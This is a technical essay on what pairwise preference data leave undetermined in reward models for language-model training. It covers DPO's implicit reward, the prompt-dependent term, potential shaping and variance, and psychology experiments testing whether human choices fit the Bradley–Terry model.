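DPO has no free term $f(x)$, because its implicit reward must correspond to probabilities that add up to 1. This doesn't limit the preferences it can describe. Rafailov and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, if $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this one. In the example, the rewards 1, 0 and −1 and the rewards 6, 5 and 4 both become 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55.

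Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, had implicit rewards that differed by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every response $y$. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero.

The selected reward satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta) = 1,$$

so its zero point depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave all three responses a probability of 1/3, DPO would select rewards of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 instead. A positive implicit reward means only that the policy produces the response more often than the reference policy does. Suppose all the responses to one prompt are equally excellent and all those to another are equally poor. The best policy is then the reference policy for both prompts, and every implicit reward is zero.

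The average implicit reward over responses from the reference policy is also negative whenever the trained and reference policies differ. In the original example it is −0.25. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to explain why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses, so these are typical of what it produces, and their average implicit reward must fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

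In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. When the researchers skipped the initial training on example summaries, the average reward showed little trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

### Comparing what data leave open with what a task needs

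Skalse and colleagues give a general test of whether such gaps in the data matter. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If the functions within each group always lead to the same result in the intended application, the data are sufficient for it, even though they don't identify the reward.

By Lemma 2, comparisons within prompts pass this test for the best policy under a KL penalty. The rewards that these comparisons can't distinguish are exactly those with the same best policy. If two rewards have the same best policy for the same $\beta$ and reference policy, the formula for the reward shows that they can differ only in $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends on the prompt alone. Unlimited comparisons of all responses to a prompt therefore leave undetermined only a term that doesn't affect the best policy.

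The extra information in noisy comparisons can determine whether the data identify the better action. Suppose an agent can reach a worst, a middle and a best outcome. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. If the returns are 0, 1 and 3, the gamble averages 1.5 and is better. If they are 0, 2 and 3, the safe action is better. An error-free judge ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so those comparisons cannot identify the better action. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the middle outcome to the worst with probability 0.731 in the first case and 0.881 in the second, so the judge's choice frequencies distinguish the two cases.

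An error-free judge could also reveal the sizes by choosing between the middle outcome and the gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles determine returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

### Rewards at every step

When an agent receives a reward at every step, there are more ways to change its rewards without changing its best behaviour. One is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every situation $s$, with zero for situations where the task has ended. The new reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

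$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1.

With $\gamma = 1$, suppose the potentials along one route are 2, 5, 1 and 0. The shaping adds 3, −4 and −1, for a total of −2. If a shorter route from the same start has potentials 2, 7 and 0, the shaping adds 5 and −7, which also total −2. Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential is left. For a language model the start is the prompt, and $-\Phi(x)$ corresponds to $f(x)$.

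*From r to Q* applies this to text by treating each token as an action and the text so far as the situation. If the winner has $N$ tokens and the loser $M$, the Bradley–Terry probability is

$$\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{N} r(s_t^w,a_t^w) - \sum_{t=1}^{M} r(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right).$$

For the best policy $\pi^*$, the total reward of a response is

$$V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

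Here $V^*(s_0)$ is the best score achievable from the prompt, including the penalty. Like $\beta\log Z(x)$, it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving the DPO loss again. The paper therefore widens its definition of equivalent rewards to include those that differ by potential shaping.

Comparisons of complete responses determine only differences in total reward, so they cannot show how much each token contributed. DPO still gives each token a definite reward, because the policy's token probabilities must add up to 1 at every position. In one example, researchers altered a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250,000 and the entry-level post to a management position. The altered words stood out in the per-token rewards. This result is encouraging but qualitative, and the split between tokens depends on the form of DPO's reward as well as on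 the data.

Unlike potential shaping, adding a constant at every step can change the reward difference between two responses. If every token earns an extra $c$, the total for a winner of $N$ tokens rises by $Nc$ and the total for a loser of $M$ tokens rises by $Mc$, so the difference changes by $(N-M)c$. This change is zero only when the responses have the same length. No choice of potentials could produce it. The potential would have to rise by $c$ with each token and end at zero, so the same prompt would need a potential of $-100c$ for a response of 100 tokens and $-200c$ for one of 200.

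Even a small constant can change the policy. Suppose two responses of 100 and 200 tokens are equally good and equally probable under the reference policy. With $c = 0.001$ per token, the longer response's reward is 0.1 higher. If $\beta$ is also 0.1, the best policy produces the longer response $\exp(0.1/0.1) \approx 2.7$ times as often as the shorter one.

### Uses of a reward that the term does not affect

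The prompt term $f(x)$ does not affect anything that depends only on reward differences within a prompt. In best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, the developer generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding $f(x)$ changes all $n$ rewards by the same amount, so the developer keeps the same response.

For the same reason, the undetermined prompt term does no harm to a search for a good response during generation. *From r to Q* shows that, with an ideal DPO policy, searching for the highest reward minus the penalty is the same as searching for the most probable response. In the experiment on Reddit posts, a search that kept five candidate texts at a time raised the win rate against the preferred summaries in the test data by 10–15%. Wider searches gave worse results and much longer summaries, which the researchers take as a sign that the search was exploiting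 errors in the learned reward. Such errors can do harm when they change the reward differences between responses.

Group-averaged baselines also remove the term. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists group normalisation as the key property of GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The average contains the same $f(x)$ as each reward, so the subtraction cancels it. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards.

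The undetermined terms also have no effect on the policy when several reward models are added together. If two models have the terms $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$, their weighted sum contains $w_1f_1(x) + w_2f_2(x)$, which is still the same for every response to the prompt. The scales of the models do matter, because a model with larger reward differences has more influence on the sum.

### Uses that it does affect

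A fixed reward threshold depends directly on the prompt term. Suppose a developer keeps only responses with a reward above 1. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the developer keeps only the first. The developer would keep neither if the prompt term were 3 lower, and both if it were 3 higher.

Other data can narrow the uncertainty. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source contains all the information in the other. For example, error-free labels might mark the stronger of these two responses as acceptable and the weaker one as unacceptable. If the comparisons put their rewards 1.5 apart, the threshold for acceptability must lie between them, so $f(x)$ can vary by at most 1.5.

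Raw average rewards are unreliable for comparing performance across prompts. If a model averages 4 on legal questions and 1 on medical ones, it isn't necessarily worse at medicine, because the whole gap could come from $f(x)$. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is safe, because $f(x)$ shifts both averages by the same amount.

Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards is harmless by itself, but it can change the differences between them after a non-linear transformation such as squaring or capping. Capping rewards at 3 has no effect on 2.0 and 0.5, but it makes 12.0 and 10.5 equal, even though both pairs differ by 1.5. Training on the capped rewards would then not push the policy towards the better response.

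Taking the minimum over several reward models is another non-linear operation. Developers may do this as a precaution, so that a response scores well only if every model gives it a high reward. In the table, model A's reward is 1 higher for the first response, and model B's is 1.5 higher for the second.

| | First response | Second response | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | First |
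| Model B | 0.5 | 2 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0 | First |
| Model A plus 5 | 6 | 5 | First |
| Minimum after the shift | 0.5 | 2 | Second |
| Average before the shift | 0.75 | 1 | Second |
| Average after the shift | 3.25 | 3.5 | Second |

Adding 5 to all of model A's rewards changes none of its preferences, but it reverses which response has the higher minimum reward across the two models. If one model's rewards are far below the other's, the minimum is always the lower model's reward. Developers can avoid this by first subtracting each model's average reward for the prompt, though the result then depends on which responses are averaged.

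### Why the term can still make training noisier

Lemma 2 describes the best policy, but training has to find that policy from samples. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm samples a response, multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Adding $f(x)$ doesn't change the average of these adjustments, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = f(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

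The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Individual adjustments can still become much larger.

Suppose a policy starts at the reference policy and chooses between two responses with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first response. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Each sampled adjustment is this gradient times the reward, so rewards of 1 and 0 give adjustments of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the adjustments to 50.5 and −50. Their average is still 0.25, but their standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 50.25, so an equally accurate estimate of the average takes about 40,000 times as many samples.

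Subtracting the average reward first removes the problem. In this example both adjustments become exactly 0.25, with or without the added 100.

Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that in RLHF, subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would leave the best policy unchanged and could reduce the variance, but estimating it takes a lot of computation. An algorithm can train a second network to estimate it, though this can also be difficult. Earlier researchers instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, a rough estimate from a single sample, but DPO needs no such baseline.

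In the DPO paper's experiment on writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference policy. But the paper's tuned version of PPO already normalised its rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of PPO's disadvantage, if any, came from an uncorrected offset.

### Whether the order of the rewards is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict preference probabilities, because its purpose is to help find good responses. They require only order consistency, which means that the learned reward $\hat r$ ranks any two prompt–response pairs in the same order as the true reward $r$. Then $\hat r$ is an increasing function of $r$, which is enough for best-of-$n$ sampling.

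The condition also covers responses to different prompts, so it is stricter than best-of-$n$ requires. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot establish it. Sun and colleagues favour collecting comparisons across prompts, partly because their assumptions imply that the rewards in such pairs differ more on average and that annotators make fewer mistakes.

If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley–Terry loss isn't the only option. Sun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict from a prompt and a single response whether that response won its comparison, then using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This doesn't recover the undetermined prompt term when each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Half the responses in each prompt's comparisons win, however good or bad they all are, so the classifier learns how a response fares against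 others to the same prompt.

There is a lower bound on how often the learned order is correct, but it applies only when the model agrees with the annotators in more than 85% of comparisons. Reward models often fall short of that on noisy preference data.

Without a KL penalty, the order of the rewards is also enough to find the best policy. As Raheja and Pochhi note, that policy always produces the response with the highest reward. With a penalty, the sizes of the differences matter as well. The table gives four sets of rewards, all in the same order, for the three responses from the first example, again with $\beta = 1$.

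| Rewards | Best policy without a penalty | Best policy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.919, 0.075, 0.007 |
| 1, 0.9, −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.626, 0.340, 0.034 |

Doubling the rewards changes both the preference probabilities and the penalised policy, although Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on differences. The policy depends on $r/\beta$, so a developer can compensate for rewards that are all twice as large as they should be by doubling $\beta$. No single value of $\beta$ can correct the last row of the table, where the transformation has shrunk one difference and enlarged another.

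As with IPO, a response can also have the higher reward without being the more probable one. For any two responses, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the better response's reward is higher by 1 and the reference policy's log-odds for that response are −2, the best policy's log-odds are −1 with $\beta = 1$, 0 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 2 with $\beta = 0.25$. The order of the rewards is correct in all three cases, but the policy favours the better response only with the smallest $\beta$.

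Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this gap by training two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at different values of $\beta$. They checked how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities each ranked the response that GPT-4 labeled better above the other. The table gives their results for the model based on Mistral 7B. The last column is a length-corrected benchmark score, for which GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4's own.

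| $\beta$ | Implicit reward correct | Policy probabilities correct | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward ranked the better response higher in 72% of pairs, but the policy gave that response a higher probability in barely half. Reducing $\beta$ narrowed the gap. The policy trained with the smallest value ranked responses best but had the lowest benchmark score of any DPO run. The other model degenerated at that value.

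Liu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, especially the one that ends a response. The answers also became longer. The penalty applies to the response as a whole, so it doesn't prevent large changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

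## Experiments on whether human choices depend only on differences

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, imagines a person who cannot decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. If a small bonus is added to the Paris trip, the person almost always chooses Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, but is still almost undecided between Paris with the bonus and Rome.

Suppose a person chooses Paris over Rome with probability 0.50, Paris with the bonus over plain Paris with probability 0.99, and Paris with the bonus over Rome with probability 0.52. The log-odds for 0.99 are 4.60, so under the Bradley-Terry model the bonus must be worth 4.60 units of reward. Paris and Rome have equal rewards, so Paris with the bonus should also beat Rome with probability 0.99, not 0.52. Replacing the sigmoid with another curve would not remove the conflict, because if Paris and Rome have the same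 number, any rule that uses only one number per option gives Paris with the bonus the same probability against both.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model anyway, with all three comparisons equally common, gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Person's probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paris with bonus over Paris | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Paris with bonus over Rome | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Rome over Paris | 0.50 | 0.67 |

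The fit ranks Rome well above Paris, although the person is indifferent between them. The same could happen with two responses that are identical except for a typo. Annotators would nearly always reject the one with the typo, and the fit would exaggerate how much the typo matters when either response is compared with a completely different one.

One explanation keeps a reward for each trip but lets the noise depend on the pair. According to Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of experiments on choice, Busemeyer and Townsend proposed that the probability of choosing A over B rises with

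$$\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{\sigma_{AB}},$$

where $u$ is the average utility, which corresponds to the reward, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noisy scores. A change of mood about Paris affects both Paris trips equally, so most of the noise cancels when the person compares them. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.05, the noise is normal, and $\sigma$ is 1 for Paris against Rome but 0.0215 for the two Paris trips. The probabilities are then $\Phi(0.05) = 0.52$ and $\Phi(0.05/0.0215) = 0.99$, as in the example.

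Adding 10 to the rewards of all three trips would still not change these probabilities. The example is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model as a description of people, because the same reward difference can produce different probabilities. The algebra still holds, since it shows only that a shared term cancels.

Tversky's own theory also reproduces the example. As Rieskamp and colleagues describe it, a person's attention settles at random on an aspect of the options, more often an important one, and the person eliminates every option that lacks it. Aspects that both options share therefore have no effect. Suppose the aspects of Paris have a total value of 10, those of Rome also total 10, and the bonus has a value of 0.8. The person always chooses Paris with the bonus over Paris alone, because the bonus is the only difference between them, but chooses Paris with the bonus over Rome with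 probability 10.8/20.8 = 0.52.

### Conditions that need no rewards

Experimenters cannot observe rewards, so they test relations between choice probabilities. Write $P(A,B)$ for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least 0.5.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires $P(A,C)$ to be at least 0.5.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires $P(A,C)$ to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.
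- The cycle condition on odds requires $P(A,C)$ to have one exact value.

Any model of the form $P(A,B) = F[u(A) - u(B)]$ with an increasing curve $F$ implies both kinds of transitivity. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that Luce's and Thurstone's models both have this form. A violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out every model of this form, whereas a violation of the cycle condition alone might mean only that $F$ isn't a sigmoid.

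Equal differences must also give equal probabilities, whatever the items are. If $P(A,B) = P(C,D)$, then $P(A,C) = P(B,D)$. For example, if poem A beats poem B as often as recipe C beats recipe D, then poem A should beat recipe C as often as poem B beats recipe D.

Rieskamp and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment with three gambles of nearly equal expected value. Gamble A offered a 29% chance of \$3.00, B a 5% chance of \$17.50 and C a 9% chance of \$9.70. People preferred A to B with probability 0.59, B to C with probability 0.72, and A to C with probability only 0.51.

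| Condition | What it requires of A over C | Does 0.51 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.50 | Yes |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 0.72 | No |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.79 | No |

The pattern appeared whether or not the participants received the winnings. Mellers and Biagini attribute it to similarity. B and C have similar chances of winning, so people focus on the prizes, and B's prize is much larger. A and C differ clearly in both chance and prize, so neither has such an obvious advantage.

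### Similarity between options

According to Rieskamp and colleagues, Tversky and Russo (1969) proved that choices satisfy strong transitivity if and only if they satisfy a substitution rule. Under this rule, if A beats C at least as often as B beats C, then A also beats D at least as often as B beats D. Replacing the common opponent may change the probabilities, but not which option does better.

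One direction is easy to see if we count a choice between an item and itself as 0.5. If $P(A,B) \ge 0.5$, then $P(A,B) \ge P(B,B)$, and replacing the second item, B, with C on both sides gives $P(A,C) \ge P(B,C)$. Similarly, if $P(B,C) \ge 0.5$, then $P(B,C) \ge P(C,C)$, and replacing the second item, C, with A gives $P(B,A) \ge P(C,A)$, which means that $P(A,C) \ge P(A,B)$. Together, these two results are strong transitivity.

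Busemeyer tested the rule in 1985 with two gambles and two certain amounts. Both gambles paid zero on average, but the standard deviation of the payoffs was 5 cents for the low-risk gamble and 50 cents for the high-risk one. Participants received money according to the outcomes.

| Alternative | Chose low-risk gamble | Chose high-risk gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 1 cent | 0.75 | 0.56 |
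| Certain gain of 1 cent | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In Bradley–Terry terms, the low-risk gamble's reward is 0.86 above the high-risk gamble's in the first row and 0.85 below it in the second, so no single reward scale fits both rows. Busemeyer and Townsend's explanation is that people can easily tell a nearly certain amount from a certain one, so even a 1-cent difference has a large effect, while the high-risk gamble's wide spread obscures the same difference.

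Violations of strong transitivity are common. Rieskamp and colleagues report them in 25% of possible triples in Coombs and Pruitt's study of gambles with different variances, and in 26% in Griswold and Luce's study of gambles for cigarettes. Rumelhart and Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and 46% of the triples violated strong transitivity.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because observed proportions vary by chance. If people are indifferent among three options, the underlying probabilities satisfy strong transitivity exactly, but the proportions observed in a long experiment will violate it about three times in four. The pattern of violations is more persuasive evidence. Mellers and Biagini reanalysed several data sets and found strong evidence that violations follow the pattern similarity predicts.

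### Why the two buses are a different problem

A well-known objection to Luce's choice axiom involves a traveller who goes to work by car or blue bus, each with probability 0.5. A red bus then becomes available, identical to the blue one except for its colour. The traveller doesn't care about colour, so the two buses may split the bus journeys, giving probabilities of 0.5 for the car and 0.25 for each bus.

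Luce's axiom predicts a probability of 1/3 for each option, because it keeps the odds of the car against the blue bus at 1 to 1. The traveller is indifferent in all three pairs, however, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the pairs exactly with three equal rewards. The objection therefore applies to the step from pairs to larger sets, which a developer takes when fitting the Plackett–Luce model to rankings. The trip example, by contrast, already applies to pairs.

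Adding an option can even make another option more popular. In an illustration from Rieskamp and colleagues, a buyer is undecided between a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. Adding a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display, which nobody has a reason to buy, makes the buyer more likely to choose the 3-pound one. Experimenters have found this effect with gambles, consumer products, job applicants and political candidates. No random utility model can explain it if the distribution of scores for the original options stays the same, even if the noise in those scores is correlated. A new option then cannot raise another option's chance of having the highest score.

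### Tversky's gambles

A violation of weak transitivity would be more serious, because then even the majority choices would form a circle. Tversky designed five gambles to produce such a violation, ranging from (a), a 7/24 chance of \$5.00, to (e), an 11/24 chance of \$4.00. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, and the expected value rose from \$1.46 to \$1.83. Each gamble's card stated the prize in figures but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing (a) with (e).

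Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. In each of five weekly sessions, these students made all ten comparisons four times, for a total of 20 choices per pair from each student. The comparisons were mixed with other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, and for five of them the violations were significant at the 5% level by Tversky's test.

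Tversky published the proportions, so we can fit the Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. The table gives the results for two of the eight people. Each figure is the probability of choosing the first gamble in the pair.

| Pair | Subject 1, observed | Subject 1, fitted | Subject 8, observed | Subject 8, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| a, c | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
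| a, d | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| a, e | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| b, c | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| b, d | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| b, e | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| c, d | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| c, e | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| d, e | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The model fits subject 1's choices badly. Between neighbouring gambles, this person usually chose the one with the larger prize, but they chose (e) over (a) 85% of the time. Each gamble won about half its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are almost equal and the fitted probabilities are all close to 50%. If the 20 choices for each pair were independent, a misfit this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million times.

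The model fits subject 8 well, since chance alone would produce a misfit at least as large about 68% of the time. It also fits subject 7, but a standard test rejects it at the 1% level for each of the other six people. Tversky selected all eight because they seemed likely to be intransitive, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common intransitive choices are. He said he wanted to find out whether reliable intransitivity could occur.

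The number of people who made circular choices also depended on the gambles. When 36 other students saw three sets of gambles in a single session, 13 met the criterion for circular choices with the original set, 6 with a set that had larger differences in the chance of winning, and 8 with a set that had smaller differences in the prize.

Tversky found a similar pattern in choices between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen selected students compared five profiles designed around their earlier choices, and 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with 20% predicted by the best fit that satisfied weak transitivity. None of the students realised that their choices were intransitive, and some firmly denied that they could be.

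To explain such choices, Tversky proposed that people compare options one attribute at a time. In the additive difference model, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0.$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is the value of $x$ on attribute $i$, and the increasing function $\phi_i$ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. If every $\phi_i$ is a straight line through zero, the sum is the difference between two totals, and each option has a single score. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the model guarantees transitivity only in this case. A person who ignores small differences has a curved $\phi_i$, so their preferences among some set of options can form a cycle. Adding the same number to every option's value on an attribute still doesn't change the preferences, because only differences enter the formula.

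### The dispute over intransitive choices

Later researchers questioned whether Tversky's participants were intransitive. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. These majority choices form a circle, but each time she chose the place closest to where she was teaching. She taught in three buildings, and from each of them the three places have a clear order by distance.

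Regenwetter and colleagues therefore model a person's choices as a mixture of rankings. The person has one complete ranking at any moment, but it can change between choices. This requires

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) - P(A,C) \le 1,$$

a condition known as the triangle inequality. To see why, note that whenever the current ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The first two orders must hold together with probability at least $P(A,B) + P(B,C) - 1$, so $P(A,C)$ cannot be smaller than that. If another adviser chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. A figure of 70% would satisfy weak transitivity but could not come from any mixture of rankings.

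After reanalysing Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that violations of the triangle inequality occur about as often as expected by chance. This supports transitivity, but it doesn't show that choices fit a single scale. For example, the adviser's choices satisfy the triangle inequality, but her odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 around the circle, where Bradley–Terry requires 1. Each place wins half its comparisons, so the fitted model would predict 0.5 for every pair. Pooling three annotators with these three rankings would produce the same figures.

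The dispute has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, summarise how different methods classify Tversky's eight participants.

| Analysis | Result for the eight participants |
|---|---|
| Tversky's own test | Five significantly violate weak transitivity |
| Iverson and Falmagne (1985), who corrected an error in that test | One does |
| More accurate recent methods | Three do |
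| Regenwetter and colleagues | At least six fit the triangle inequality |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), with Bayesian methods | Strong evidence against weak transitivity for six, and against the triangle inequality for three |

Ranyard and colleagues then used Tversky's data and four replications to compare an additive difference model with a model in which people ignore differences below a threshold. For two-thirds of the participants for whom these models made predictions, a model that predicts violations of weak transitivity fitted well and better than the alternatives. So some people probably do make intransitive choices with these gambles.

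Elsewhere, intransitivity seems to be unusual. Rieskamp and colleagues think that violations of weak transitivity are relatively rare and that descriptive theories should generally rule them out. They consider violations of strong transitivity more common. But the Bradley–Terry model requires much more than weak transitivity, and people's choices among the three gambles from 1992 contradict it even though their preferences don't form a cycle.

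### Where a single scale works

A single scale works better when options are about equally similar to one another, or equally easy to tell apart. Rieskamp and colleagues think simple one-scale models should suffice in such cases, but say these cases are fairly unusual in consumer choice. Bradley's taste test of four variations of one product may have been such a case, since the model's misfit was well within what chance would produce.

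The S-shape also has some direct support. In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people to accept or reject gambles with fixed chances and gradually larger prizes. The share of acceptances rose along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping from zero to one at some prize. Experiments on loudness, heaviness and brightness produce much the same kind of curve. Only the prize changed, so people did not have to trade one attribute against another. Many increasing curves have a similar shape, so the result does not show that the sigmoid is the right one.

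### Testing preference data for language models

Pukdee and colleagues call transitivity a well-known limitation of the Bradley–Terry model and cite several methods that try to overcome it. Ordinary preference data for language models can hardly reveal circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A), because most responses appear in only one comparison. Testing for them requires comparing every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt.

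Even then, some circles will appear by chance. The three responses to prompt A had rewards of 2.0, 0.5 and 0. If a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model votes once on each pair, the votes form a circle with probability

$$2 \times 0.818 \times 0.622 \times 0.119 = 0.12.$$

If three responses have equal rewards and each pair gets one vote, the model predicts a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, with probability 0.25. Circles in single votes, whether from people or from language models acting as judges, are therefore evidence against the model only if they occur more often than it predicts for the same responses. Repeated votes on each pair give a clearer test because they can be used to estimate the choice probabilities.

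Another test checks calibration by comparing predicted probabilities with observed agreement. Among pairs with a prediction of 0.70, annotators should choose the favoured response about 70% of the time. But a reward model can pass this test and still be wrong about every pair. Suppose half of these pairs are near-duplicates, where annotators choose the favoured response 90% of the time, and half are very different responses, where they choose it 50% of the time. The average is still 70%. Checking calibration separately for similar and dissimilar pairs would reveal the problem that the trip example predicts.

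Two votes on each pair can also be used to check predictions. If the true probability is 0.818, two independent votes agree with probability 0.818² + 0.182² = 0.70. Disagreement can come from differences in taste or from individual inconsistency. Hey (2001) measured inconsistency by asking 53 people to make the same 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average, they changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two. Some of the randomness in choice data therefore comes from individuals, though some participants may have been indifferent between certain gambles, and the experiment did not let them say so.

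### Preferences without a scalar reward

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose abandoning the single score. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses and directly predicts the probability that one is preferable to the other. This probability need not come from a reward difference, so the model can represent circular preferences and the trip example.

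Training without rewards needs another definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

Take the circular example in which A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The equilibrium policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Against this mixture, B wins with probability

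$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.5,$$

and A and C also win exactly half the time, so no competing policy can do better. A Bradley–Terry fit with equally common comparisons gives A the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy would always produce A, although C beats A 60% of the time.

The two approaches can differ even when preferences don't form a circle. In the earlier example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, most annotators prefer A to both B and C, so the equilibrium policy always produces A, but the fitted rewards rank B first. When the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, both approaches favour the response with the highest reward.

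A preference model has no reward and therefore no undetermined $f(x)$, but it doesn't show whether the responses to a prompt are good either. It also takes more work to use, since comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, whereas scoring them with a reward model takes 16.

A reward model can be useful without being exactly true. If circular preferences are rare, a single ranking will usually agree with most majority choices. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. Fitting Bradley–Terry to the three gambles from 1992, with equally common comparisons, gives probabilities of 0.49 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C and 0.61 for A over C. Each is about 0.10 away from the observed figure. The fit puts B slightly above A, so best-of-$n$ sampling would choose B over A, even though people chose A over B 59% of the time.

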